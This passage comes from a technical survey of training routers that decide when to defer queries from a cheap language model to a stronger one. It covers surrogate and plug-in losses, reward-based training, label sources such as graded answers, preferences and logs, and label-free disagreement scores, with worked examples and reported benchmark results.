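Their loss, which follows Mao and colleagues, also weights the rows differently. Each choice's weight is the total loss from the alternatives, so with two choices the weight on deferring is the loss from keeping, and the weight on keeping is the loss from deferring. When both models are wrong, the weights are 1.01 on deferring and 1.10 on keeping, compared with 0 and 0.09 in the earlier scheme. The difference between the two weights is unchanged in every row, so the best rule still minimises the loss. But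 the 15 queries that neither model can answer now account for almost half of the training weight, up from about 4%, and they keep the router's scores close to the threshold between keeping and deferring. This is harmless with unlimited data, but with a few thousand rows, small errors in the scores are more likely to change the router's choice.

Montreuil and colleagues used this approach to train a router with 4.39 million parameters, about 0.35% as many as the 1-billion-parameter Llama model it served. The task was to find the exact words in a passage that answer a question. The router could leave a question to Llama or send it to one of two specialised models. As they raised the penalty for using the specialists, the router used them less and accuracy fell gradually. They report that the system was at least four times as efficient as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with comparable accuracy.

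They also ran the two-model case, with a small and a large specialist, against three routers from earlier work. When the large model was free to call, all four routers gave exactly the right words on 84.2% of questions, which is what one would see if they all sent everything to the same model. With a price on the large model, Montreuil and colleagues report accuracy divided by cost:

| Price of the large model | Their router | Three earlier routers |
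|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.16 | 3.36 to 3.37 |
| 0.50 | 3.04 | 1.68 |

This measure favors a router that seldom calls the large model, because a small cost in the denominator can offset a large drop in accuracy. The comparison shows that their router responds to the price, but not that it picks better questions to defer.

### Plug-in estimators

A router can also estimate the quantities in the best rule directly, without a surrogate loss for the decision. A plug-in estimator predicts each model's expected loss on the query and picks the model with the lower value. For two models, one trains a predictor p̂(x) on whether the cheap model was right and another, q̂(x), on whether the strong one was. The router defers when q̂(x) − p̂(x) exceeds the price of deferring.

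Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, arrived at this method after finding a fault in the joint losses. Both the softmax and the one-vs-all surrogate had their first tests with experts who were free to consult. Once deferral has a fixed price c, the general softmax loss, with the largest possible cost in place of each row's own largest, contains an extra term:

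c · Σ_k ( −log s_k(x) ), summed over all classes.

This term gives some credit to every label, right or wrong, a technique known as label smoothing. For an image whose label is certain and on which the expert is always wrong, with 100 classes and c = 0.1, the optimal share is (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 10) = 0.10 for the right label and 0.1 / 11 = 0.009 for each wrong one. With c = 0, these would be 1 and 0. The right label still has the largest share, so the loss is still consistent, but the margin is only 0.09, and a network trained on limited data can easily mix the labels up.

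Narasimhan and colleagues saw this on a 100-class image task, where a small classifier could defer to a larger one. As they raised the penalty for deferring, the small classifier did worse even on its training images. The one-vs-all loss had the same problem. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), later work traced the same flattening to the number of classes and proposed a one-stage loss without the redundant term.

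This problem is less severe when routing between two frozen language models, because the router only chooses whether to keep or defer a query and has no long list of labels to smooth over. The fix still helps, though. Narasimhan and colleagues train with the deferral cost set to zero and apply the actual cost only when deciding whether to defer. They estimate class probabilities with softmax and the expert's error rate with a one-vs-all term, since each works better for the quantity it estimates. The same two estimates then work for any deferral cost.

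A weighted classifier has to be retrained when the price of deferring changes, because the price is part of its weights. Training it at a price of zero and raising its threshold later defers the wrong queries, because it ranks queries by the odds that the strong model is the better one, while the best rule uses the difference between the two models' probabilities of being right. Suppose that on one query, the probability that only the strong model is right is 0.04, and the probability that only the cheap model is right is 0.01. On another query, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.20. The classifier's scores are 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, so a rising threshold drops the second query first. But deferring gains 0.03 on the first query and 0.20 on the second, so at a price of 0.09 only the second is worth deferring.

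Plug-in estimators have a guarantee much like the one in the previous section for rules that use an estimated gain. For a pair of frozen models, the average excess loss is at most the average error of p̂ plus the average error of q̂. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their system. This worst-case bound is not very reassuring. In the three-kinds example, the best rule's loss is 0.075 below that of always using the strong model, so average errors of 0.04 in each predictor could, in principle, eliminate that advantage.

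Predicting two probabilities well may also be harder than predicting which is larger. For that reason Narasimhan and colleagues offer a second method, which freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral score:

(loss from keeping) · φ(r(x)) + (loss from deferring) · φ(−r(x)).

For a pair of frozen models, this is the same weighted logistic regression that Montreuil and colleagues use, except that the two methods count calls differently. With one cheap and one strong model, most methods in the literature either fit one weighted classifier or fit two predictors and subtract one's output from the other's.

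### What consistency leaves open

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data and a controller flexible enough to represent the best rule. Routers in practice have neither, since they may learn from a few thousand graded queries and are kept small to limit running costs.

With limited data, two consistent methods can perform very differently. Mozannar and Sontag compared their surrogate with another consistent method, which trains one network to classify and a second to predict whether the expert is correct, then defers if the second is more confident. With 2,000 training images, their surrogate reached 70.12% accuracy and the two-network method reached 62.33%.

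Quantitative bounds are of limited help. For the softmax surrogate with one expert, a bound from earlier work, cited in the paper on the decoupled loss (described below), limits the excess deferral loss to twice the square root of the excess surrogate loss. To guarantee no more than one extra error per 100 queries, training would have to bring the surrogate within 0.000025 of its minimum. Nobody can verify that for a neural network, so the bound is mainly a reason to think that minimizing the surrogate also moves the deferral loss toward its minimum.

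A controller that is too simple can learn the wrong rule however much data it has. Suppose a router scores each query as β times its length, so it defers every query if β is positive and none if β is negative. Queries are either 100 or 1,000 words long. Deferring all the short ones would lower the total loss by 3, and deferring all the long ones would raise it by 1. This router does best by deferring everything, which lowers the total loss by 2. But the slope of the logistic surrogate at β = 0 also weights each group's change in loss by query length. In units of 100 words, this gives 1 × 3 = 3 in favor of deferring and 10 × 1 = 10 against. Training therefore makes β negative, and the router defers nothing. A router that could treat the two lengths separately would avoid this error.

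Mozannar and Sontag found a similar result on 200 simulated problems with linear models. Their loss has an optional setting that ignores the classifier's mistakes wherever the expert is right. This setting makes the loss inconsistent, yet it beat the two-network method by 6.4 points on average, while the consistent setting only matched that method. A linear classifier could not fit all the data, and the inconsistent loss let it sacrifice accuracy on the part that the expert could handle.

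Theorists have responded by proving guarantees for a given family of controllers, usually called H. An H-consistency bound relates the excess surrogate loss within H to the excess deferral loss within H, with a correction for what H can't represent. Realizable H-consistency means that if some member of H makes no errors, minimising the surrogate within H will find one that makes almost none. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes that no earlier surrogate had all of these properties. A year later, Mao, Mohri and Zhong derived two-stage losses that have them when there are two experts, as with one cheaper and one stronger model.

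The realizable guarantee, at least as Mozannar and Sontag define it, seldom applies to language models because it requires a controller with zero loss. In the running example, neither model can answer 15 of the 100 queries, so no such controller exists.

### Losses from 2026

Much of the recent work concerns larger pools of experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, examined five earlier losses and found a flaw in each:

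| Loss | Fault |
|---|---|
| Softmax with one term per correct expert | A row with six correct experts counts seven times as much as in ordinary training |
| Softmax that credits one correct expert per row | Training pushes down the scores of the other correct experts |
| Total share of all correct choices | Training can't tell a good expert from a mediocre one that is right on the same row |
| Asymmetric softmax | Errors about the experts leak into the classifier's training |
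| One-vs-all | The class probabilities need not sum to 1 |

Their own loss keeps the two jobs apart. The classifier has an ordinary softmax, and each expert has an independent logistic predictor of whether it is right:

−log s_y(x) − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ t_j · log u_j(x) + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j(x)) ].

Here J is the number of experts, t_j is 1 if expert j was right on the row and 0 otherwise, u_j is the predicted probability that t_j is 1, and λ sets how fast the experts' part learns compared with the classifier's. Each expert's score has no effect on the training of the other scores or the classifier.

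The main test used CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who largely duplicate one another. A good method should ignore the duplicates. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Classifier alone, never deferring | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| One correct expert per row | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
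| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Total share of correct choices | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

The other three losses score far below a classifier that never defers, and the decoupled loss improves on that classifier by only about one point.

For a pair of models, most of these faults are mild or absent. Training can't suppress a second correct expert if there is only one, and a row can count at most twice. The leak in the asymmetric softmax was about a quarter as large with one expert as with 17. Montreuil and colleagues remark that their separation also works with frozen models. With two frozen models, it means fitting one logistic predictor to each and comparing the results. This is the plug-in estimator, so the newest design supports a simple and fairly old method.

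Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, address a different failure. If one model is the best choice for most queries, a router can reach a low training loss by always choosing it. Their method, MILD, gives each model k its own margin ρ_k, and divides the differences between scores by it:

log Σ_j exp( (f_j(x) − f_k(x)) / ρ_k ).

With a larger margin, model k must lead by more to reach the same low loss. The theory suggests margins that grow with the cube root of the number of rows on which a model is the best choice, so the model that is best on the most rows needs the largest lead.

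The MILD experiments used mathematics and history questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. The router was a small language model trained on 4,000 queries. The baseline was the two-stage loss that Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. The "ideal" row shows an oracle with access to the results.

| Setting | Router | 7B model | 1.5B model | 0.5B model | Deferral loss |
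|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | Ideal | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% | – |
| Errors only | Two-stage baseline | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.438 ± 0.080 |
| Errors only | MILD | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 0.425 ± 0.080 |
| Errors and calls | Ideal | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Errors and calls | Two-stage baseline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.928 ± 0.030 |
| Errors and calls | MILD | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% | 0.813 ± 0.040 |

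Cortes and colleagues stress how closely MILD matches the ideal share of queries for each model, but a router can easily match those shares while sending the wrong queries to each model. When only errors count, MILD comes within about a point of the ideal share for the largest model, yet its loss improves by only 0.013, far less than the variation between runs. In that setting, always using the strongest model may have been close to the best rule the router could learn from the text of a question.

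The result with call costs is stronger, and part of it does come from the margins, since the loss was 0.884 with equal margins. But the improvement is larger than the stated costs seem to allow. These are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 per call for the largest, middle and smallest models. If they are added to an error cost of 1, moving a query from the smallest model to the largest can reduce the total by at most 0.1, and moving it to the middle one by at most 0.5. Given the share of queries MILD sent to each model, the loss could then fall by about 0.06, but it fell by 0.115. Presumably the loss used the costs on a different scale.

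With two models and unlimited data, setting the slope of MILD's loss to zero gives a router that defers when W_defer / ρ_strong is greater than W_keep / ρ_cheap. This matches the best rule only if the margins ρ_strong and ρ_cheap are equal. Cortes and colleagues state a consistency bound for all positive margins, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Unequal margins shift the threshold in favour of the model that is less often the best choice. That may well help a router that would otherwise collapse, but an operator could also shift the threshold explicitly.

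### Training on a reward

Unlike the losses above, which need both models' results on each training row, reinforcement learning needs only the result of the model that the router chose. The router defers with probability s(x), and training updates its parameters to make choices that earn high rewards more likely. xRouter (2025) is trained this way, with a reward that accounts for cost.

If the reward is minus the deferral loss, the method aims at the right target without a surrogate. The average reward on a query is a weighted average of the rewards for keeping and deferring, and so it changes smoothly with s. When s is the logistic function of a score z, the slope of the average reward with respect to z is

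s(1 − s) · (g(x) − 0.09).

This is positive exactly when the best rule defers, so training moves s in the right direction on every query.

The difficulty is the factor s(1 − s), which is almost zero when the router's deferral probability s is near 0 or 1. Suppose the router defers a query with probability 0.01, and only the strong model gets that query right. The slope is 0.0099 × 0.91, or about 0.009. Weighted logistic regression would have a slope of 0.99 × 0.91, or about 0.90, and would correct the mistake a hundred times as fast. The loss based on the total share of correct choices has the same factor, and Montreuil and colleagues found that a router trained with it ended up deferring every input in a test on forest-cover data. Sampling the router's choices also adds noise, because each query yields only one model's outcome and the other's has to be inferred. If an operator already has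 graded answers from both models, reinforcement learning discards half of that information. It makes more sense when running both models on every training query is too expensive, or when the controller makes a series of calls and only their combined result can be graded.

One natural reward for the router is 1 minus the cost of the call for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores the cost of a call when the answer is wrong. Suppose a call costs 0.01 on the cheap model and 0.10 on the strong one, and their chances of answering a query correctly are 0.01 and 0.05. Deferring adds 0.04 to the chance of a right answer but 0.09 to the cost, so the best rule keeps the query on the cheap model. The expected reward, however, is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for keeping the query and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for deferring it. A router trained on this reward will therefore learn to pay for the strong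 model on queries that the strong model nearly always gets wrong.

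## Where the training labels come from

The losses in the previous section require a table showing whether each model answered each past query correctly. The method used to build this table affects which queries the router learns to defer.

### Graded answers from both models

The most direct method is to run both models on every training query and grade both answers. The calls are fairly cheap. At the Anthropic prices in the first section, an 80-token answer from Opus 5.5 to a 1,800-token query costs just under a cent, so 5,000 of them cost about $44. Grading is almost free when a program can compare the answer with a key, but open-ended answers need an expert. The marking criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, were developed with 262 physicians.

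This difference in cost biases the choice of training queries toward questions with clear answers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Meta-Router* that a dataset restricted to such questions may not represent what people ask in daily practice. A router trained on it learns which exam questions need the strong model and may misjudge everyday ones.

A single graded answer is also a noisy label, because a language model may answer the same query differently each time. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six models and 200 training queries from each of three benchmarks. Each query was reworded five ways, and each model answered each version five times. The best-scoring model changed between samples on 97% of the graduate-level science questions, 67% of the reading questions and 65% of the mathematics problems. The rates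 would presumably be lower with only two models.

This sampling noise does not bias the router, because right and wrong answers average out over many queries. Sampling each query repeatedly reduces the noise, but the same calls could go to new queries instead. Suppose a router cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of query, which the cheap model answers correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With 3,200 calls, sampling one answer to each of 3,200 queries estimates the model's average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Sampling 32 answers to each of 100 queries gives a standard error of about 4 points. Repeated sampling therefore makes sense when queries or answer keys are scarce, but not when calls are the main expense.

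Lai and colleagues found that labels from repeated samples generally improved routers. Their labels also subtract a penalty for variability:

mean quality − λ · mean cost − β · standard deviation of quality.

The best rule has no such penalty, and a large β can make the worse model score higher. With β = 1, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.30 − 0.46 = −0.16 before costs, while a model that is always wrong scores 0.

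### Soft labels

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Firewall Routing*, studied sampled labels for a single pair, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. They drew 32 answers from each model for more than 68,000 trivia and mathematics questions, over 4 million answers in all. A hard label is 1 if the cheap model did at least as well as the strong one and 0 otherwise. A soft label is a fraction between 0 and 1, such as the share of samples in which that happened. (Hybrid LLM, an earlier router, used a similar share but counted slightly worse cheap answers as good enough.)

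Peng and colleagues wanted to stop the router from deferring queries that defeat both models. Their "soft blocking" label for keeping a query is

1 − (1 − p)q,

where p and q are the shares of right answers from the cheap and the strong model. The router therefore defers queries with a high (1 − p)q, the chance that the strong model is right and the cheap one wrong. If neither model ever succeeds, this is zero.

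If the cheaper model answers a query correctly with probability p and the stronger model with probability q, deferring raises the chance of a right answer by q − p = (1 − p)q − p(1 − q). The label includes only the first term, so it omits the chance that deferring replaces a right answer with a wrong one. As a result, a query with p = q = 0.5 scores 0.25 but gains nothing from deferral, while a query with p = 0.9 and q = 1 scores lower, at 0.10, but gains 0.10.

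"Hard blocking" labels a query 1 (keep) if the strong model did no better than the cheap one, and p otherwise. If the strong model gets a query right once in 32 attempts and the cheap model never does, the label is 0, the strongest possible signal to defer.

The table compares routers trained on different labels. Each router's score is the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that it recovers, averaged over deferral rates, so a random router scores 50%. The training data included nothing comparable to the programming test.

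| Label | Answers per query (cheap + strong) | Trivia | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's share right | 32 + 0 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| Strong model's share right | 0 + 32 | 54.3 | 66.0 | 49.2 |
| Hard label | 32 + 32 | 52.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| Hard blocking | 32 + 32 | 53.2 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Hard blocking, one strong answer | 32 + 1 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 54.4 |
| Soft blocking | 32 + 32 | 55.0 | 66.7 | 53.1 |

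Labels based only on the cheap model's results were barely better than chance on the two familiar tasks. The cheap model answered only about 10% of the trivia questions and 8% of the mathematics problems correctly, so the gain from deferring depended mostly on whether the strong model could answer. Labels that use one answer from the strong model are the best value, because they lose little accuracy and avoid 31 of the 32 calls to the strong model.

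### Human preferences

Preference labels record which of two answers someone liked better, so they can cover queries that have no answer key. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) took 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and pick a winner or declare a tie. The votes were already available, but on average fewer than 0.1% of them compared any given pair of models.

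Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena ranking. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as cheap, then trained routers to predict whether the strong model would win. The labels therefore describe typical models of each tier rather than the two models the router will choose between. They also reflect the questions Arena visitors ask and the answers they prefer.

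Four kinds of router sent questions to either GPT-4 or Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much. When trained only on Arena votes, they performed close to random routing on the exam benchmark MMLU and slightly worse than random on school mathematics. On MMLU, they recovered 47–52% of the performance gap between the two models. Adding about 1,500 graded MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, raised that to 57–60%.

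Another remedy was to have GPT-4 judge about 120,000 pairs of answers, which cost roughly $700. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the best router then recovered half of the quality gap between the cheaper model and GPT-4 by sending 13% of queries to GPT-4, while a random router needed to send 49%. A language model also grades MT Bench, so the training labels and the test scores were produced in a similar way.

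The paper became known for cutting costs by more than half without losing quality. Its detailed savings are ratios of GPT-4 calls between the random router and the best learned one:

| Benchmark | Saving when recovering 50% of the gap | Saving when recovering 80% |
|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 3.66 times | 2.49 times |
| MMLU | 1.41 times | 1.14 times |
| School mathematics | 1.49 times | 1.27 times |

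The savings reach a factor of two only on MT Bench. They would be larger compared with sending every query to GPT-4, but a random router would also achieve much of that increase. The models and prices are now out of date. A more lasting result is that the routers also worked on MT Bench with pairs of Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 models absent from the training data, which suggests that they had learned something general about which queries are hard.

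### Correcting preference labels

If preference votes overstate the strong model's advantage by the same amount on every query, a router trained on them defers too often, but a higher threshold fixes that. If the overstatement varies by query, the router defers the wrong queries. Suppose the estimated gain from deferring, based on votes, is 0.5 for questions about drug doses and 0.3 for requests to draft a letter, while experts estimate 0.1 and 0.3. A router trained on the votes defers the dose questions first, even though the experts' estimates show a larger gain for the letter requests.

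Zhang and colleagues correct for this with a small set of expert grades. They define the bias on query x as

Δ(x) = gain according to experts − gain according to preferences,

which is −0.4 for the dose questions and 0 for the letters. They add an estimate of Δ(x) to each preference label, then train one router on the corrected labels and the expert grades together. No query needs both kinds of label. A simple estimate of Δ fits one predictor to each kind and subtracts. Zhang and colleagues use refinements from causal inference, where the same calculation estimates how a treatment's effect varies between patients. Here the "treatment" is grading by experts instead of by preference. The method needs the two sets of queries to overlap, since it cannot learn the bias on a topic that experts never graded.

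The correction was tested on HealthBench with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strong model and the smaller Gemma 3 12B as the weak one. The preference labels overstated the strong model's advantage on average. Routers trained on a plain mixture of preference labels and expert grades did little better than choosing a model at random, even with several hundred expert grades. The corrected routers did better, especially with only 100 expert grades. Subtracting the average bias from every preference label barely helped, as expected if the bias varies by query.

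GPT-5-mini, not people, produced both sets of labels in this experiment. It used the physicians' criteria for the expert grades but not for the preferences. The result therefore concerns the bias of an automatic judge that has no grading criteria. The advantage over training on the expert grades alone largely disappeared when the researchers did not first put the two kinds of label on a common scale.

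### Logs from a system in use

A deployed system produces training data at almost no extra cost, but each log entry records only the result from the model that the existing routing policy chose. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as the usual situation in router training.

Logs collected under an old routing rule can make the strong model look worse than the cheap one, because the strong model may have received harder queries. For example, if half of all queries are hard and the rest are easy, and the rule sends 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones to the strong model, then 90% of the strong model's queries are hard, compared with 10% of the cheap model's.

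| | Cheap model right | Strong model right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy queries | 90% | 95% |
| Hard queries | 30% | 70% |
| All queries | 60% | 82.5% |
| Queries each model received | 84% | 72.5% |

If the log records the probability of each choice, dividing each result by that probability corrects this bias. The few easy queries that went to the strong model then count ten times each, and the model's estimated accuracy returns to 82.5% on average. However, the estimate is noisy because a handful of entries can dominate it.

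Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, use a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a prediction and corrects it where the log has a result:

estimate = prediction + (result − prediction) / probability of the choice.

If the old rule did not choose a model, the estimate for that model is the prediction. Suppose the prediction for the strong model is 0.7, its true chance of being right is 0.8, and the old rule chose it with probability 0.1. The estimate is 3.7 after a right answer, −6.3 after a wrong one, and 0.7 when the rule did not choose the model. The first two values fall outside the range of a probability, but the average of all three, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.8. With enough data, the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the choice probabilities are correct.

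Tsiourvas and colleagues simulated logs from a benchmark of 13 models by keeping one model's result per query. When calls were free, a router that ignored how the logged model was chosen scored 66.9, their best method scored 85.0, and a router with access to every model's result scored 86.0. Fitting a separate predictor to each model's log entries scored 83.3, so most of the improvement did not need the more elaborate method. Unusually, the simulation was more likely to choose a model for a query if that model had answered it correctly. A real router cannot choose that way, and doing so conflicts with the method's assumption that nothing outside the recorded query features affects both the choice and the result.

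The method also assumes that each model had some chance of receiving each query. A router with a fixed threshold violates this assumption because it never sends queries above the threshold to the cheap model. To make the router's logs usable, an operator can reverse a small random share of its decisions and record the probability of reversal. *The Replay Gap* (2026) finds that the problem is harder for agents that take many steps, because each action is free text and the old policy had almost no chance of producing most of the actions one would want to evaluate.

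When users pick the model themselves, the log may not record their reasons. Someone who likes concise prose, for example, may choose a model known for it and also rate that model highly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, together with rerunning each model on stored queries, is enough to estimate each model's value. The experiment shows how people rate a given answer to a given query, and the reruns supply the answers. The large log is then useful only for reducing noise. The proof covers single exchanges, not conversations in which a user's reactions shape the next answer.

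Correcting more fully for selection bias can lead to worse decisions. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) analyses a log with both clicks, used as the recorded score, and likes, used to represent what the operator wants. The old policy and the click score favoured different models, so their errors partly cancelled out. Removing the selection bias perfectly left a larger loss than the paper's own method did, because the bias no longer offset the mismatch between clicks and likes.

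### Labels without ground truth

The work by Noorani and colleagues, some of whose results appear earlier, avoids grading altogether. Their controller runs in a cascade, so it can see the cheap model's answer w. Let T(y) be the probability that y is the right answer to the query, and S(y) the probability that the strong model gives y. Then

gain = Σ_y T(y) · S(y) − T(w).

The sum is the strong model's chance of being right, and T(w) is the chance that the cheaper model's answer is right. This line assumes that, for a given query, the strong model's random variation is unrelated to which answer is right. The assumption always holds if the query has one fixed correct answer.

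Nobody knows T without grading. The derivation's only approximation is to replace T with S:

gain ≈ Σ_y S(y)² − S(w).

The sum of squares is the probability that two independent runs of the strong model agree. Rewriting agreement as disagreement gives the "corrected disagreement" score:

[1 − S(w)] − [1 − Σ_y S(y)²].

This is how often the strong model disagrees with the cheap answer, minus how often it disagrees with itself.

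Suppose the cheap model answers 15, and the strong model answers 12 in 80% of runs, 15 in 15% and 20 in 5%. It disagrees with the cheap answer 85% of the time. Two of its own runs agree with probability 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665, so it disagrees with itself 33.5% of the time. The score is 0.85 − 0.335 = 0.515. The actual gain depends on the right answer:

| Right answer | Gain from deferring |
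|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 − 0 = 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.15 − 1 = −0.85 |
| 20 | 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 |

Weighting these gains by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gives 0.515. The score is therefore the expected gain if each answer's probability of being correct equals the fraction of the time the strong model gives it.

Subtracting the strong model's disagreement with itself matters when that model is guessing. If its runs split evenly among five answers, including the cheaper model's, it disagrees with both the cheaper model and itself 80% of the time. The raw disagreement is almost as high as for the previous query, but the corrected score is zero.

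Computing the score directly would require several calls to the strong model, which would defeat the purpose of routing. Noorani and colleagues make those calls only in advance, on training queries, and fit two small predictors to the two disagreement rates. The predictors use the cheap model's internal activations, so the operator needs access to that model's internals but can call the strong model through an ordinary commercial API. Measuring disagreement also requires a test for whether two answers are equivalent. The test was a matching final answer for mathematics, a matching result for database queries, and the same behaviour on hidden unit tests for programs. Many operators would not have such unit tests.

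### How well corrected disagreement works

The table gives accuracy in percent when the cascade defers 30% of queries, with one answer from the cheaper model per query. The oracle defers the queries with the largest true gains.

| Task | Cheap model alone | Corrected disagreement | Raw disagreement | Trained on cheap model's correctness | Token uncertainty | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
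| Mathematics | 38.0 | 56.8 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Database queries | 49.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 78.3 |
| Programming | 44.7 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 70.8 |

The controller trained on corrected disagreement clearly outperforms the one trained on correctness in mathematics, but barely does so on database queries, as in the earlier results for a deferral rate of 20%. Nearly all of the lead in mathematics came from subtracting the strong model's disagreement with itself.

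This is weaker evidence against grading than it seems, because the graded controller was trained to predict only whether the cheap model was right. Noorani and colleagues did not compare their score with a controller trained on both models' grades, which could estimate the gain from deferring to the stronger model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also avoids labels by comparing models, but it still recommends supervised routers wherever labelled data can be collected.

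Sampling the cheaper model repeatedly can also match corrected disagreement. With eight answers per mathematics query and half of the queries deferred, a rule based on how often the cheaper model's answers agreed reached 69.4%, against 68.6% for corrected disagreement. Corrected disagreement still did better on database queries and programs, where equivalent answers are harder to recognise.

The score is most attractive for agents, because it is hard to grade a single step of a long task but easy to compare two proposed actions. Noorani and colleagues tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the cheap model and a model trained for the task as the strong one. The strong model's actions lead to situations that the cheap model would not reach alone, so Noorani and colleagues collected training data in rounds, running the current controller in each.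 The table shows the percentage of 200 test tasks completed at each deferral rate, with standard errors of 1.5 to 3.5 points.

| Rule | 20% of steps | 40% of steps | 60% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected disagreement | 21.0 | 46.0 | 76.5 |
| Raw disagreement | 6.5 | 26.0 | 71.5 |
| Cheap model's agreement with itself | 4.5 | 14.5 | 41.0 |
| Random choice | 16.0 | 20.0 | 50.5 |

The advantage over random choice is large at 40% and 60% but could be due to chance at 20%. On a measure that gives partial credit, raw disagreement scored higher at 60% (0.88 against 0.83). In a second test, where agents had to call software functions, the correction made no clear difference. The strong model in that test, GPT-5-mini, often failed too.

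### When the strong model is confidently wrong

The approximation fails worst when the strong model gives the same wrong answer every time and the cheap model is right. The score is then 1, its maximum, while the true gain is −1. More sampling does not help, because every sample from the strong model gives the same answer.

Suppose the strong model is this consistent on all hundred queries from the first section. The score is then 1 where the two models' answers differ and 0 where they agree. A controller that defers on every disagreement always gives the same answer as the strong model, so it gets 80 right. It misses the 5 queries that only the cheap model gets right. A controller trained on graded answers could in principle keep the cheap model's answers to those queries and get more than 80 right.

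The result also depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer to the 15 queries they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. At the 60% rate, the models in the example would share 9 wrong answers and differ on 6, bringing the total number of disagreements to 31. With a budget of 20 deferrals, the controller would have to pick among these at random and would score about 75, slightly below the 76 for perfect knowledge of the cheap model's errors.

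Shared errors do not themselves cause bad deferrals, since the strong model would have repeated the mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the controller in the example would waste only about 2 deferrals on queries that neither model can answer, instead of 6. Treating agreement as proof of correctness would still be dangerous, because the two models would agree on 73 queries and be wrong on 13 of them, and the disagreement data would not reveal those errors.

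Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models even when their makers and designs differ. A cheap and a strong model from one provider are therefore likely to share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, because shared errors counted as correct. Correct answers also counted as errors wherever the key was wrong. If an operator used the strong model's answers as the key, no training example could show the cheap model right and the strong one wrong.

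A small graded sample can show how common shared errors are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models give the same wrong answer, among all pairings of their runs in which at least one is wrong. In the example with 9 shared errors, at least one model is wrong on 40 queries, so the share is 9 / 40, or about 23%.

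## What the controller sees before it decides

A controller has to estimate the gain from deferring each query using the information available when it decides, and better information usually takes more computation or time to get.

### Before any answer exists

Apart from simple features such as length, the useful input that takes the least compute is a text embedding of the query. A small text model turns the query into a list of numbers, and queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A router trained on these embeddings learns which groups of similar queries a model tends to fail.

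Regions of the embedding space that predict how well the models do on one kind of query may not do so on another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes a controller that looked up how the models had done on the most similar past queries. Its AUROC was 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic, where position in the embedding space tracked difficulty almost perfectly. On a new dataset it fell to 0.518, about chance, as the researchers had predicted before running the test.

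A language model's internal activations give the controller a richer input. As the model reads a prompt, each layer computes a vector of activations for every token, and the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. Reading a prompt takes much less compute than writing an answer, and a linear probe, here a logistic regression on one of these vectors, adds almost no compute. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for one based on query length.

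The signal weakens when a model reasons at length before it answers. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high improved its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Presumably, whether the answer is correct then depends more on what the model writes after reading the prompt. A small neural network recovered most of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76.

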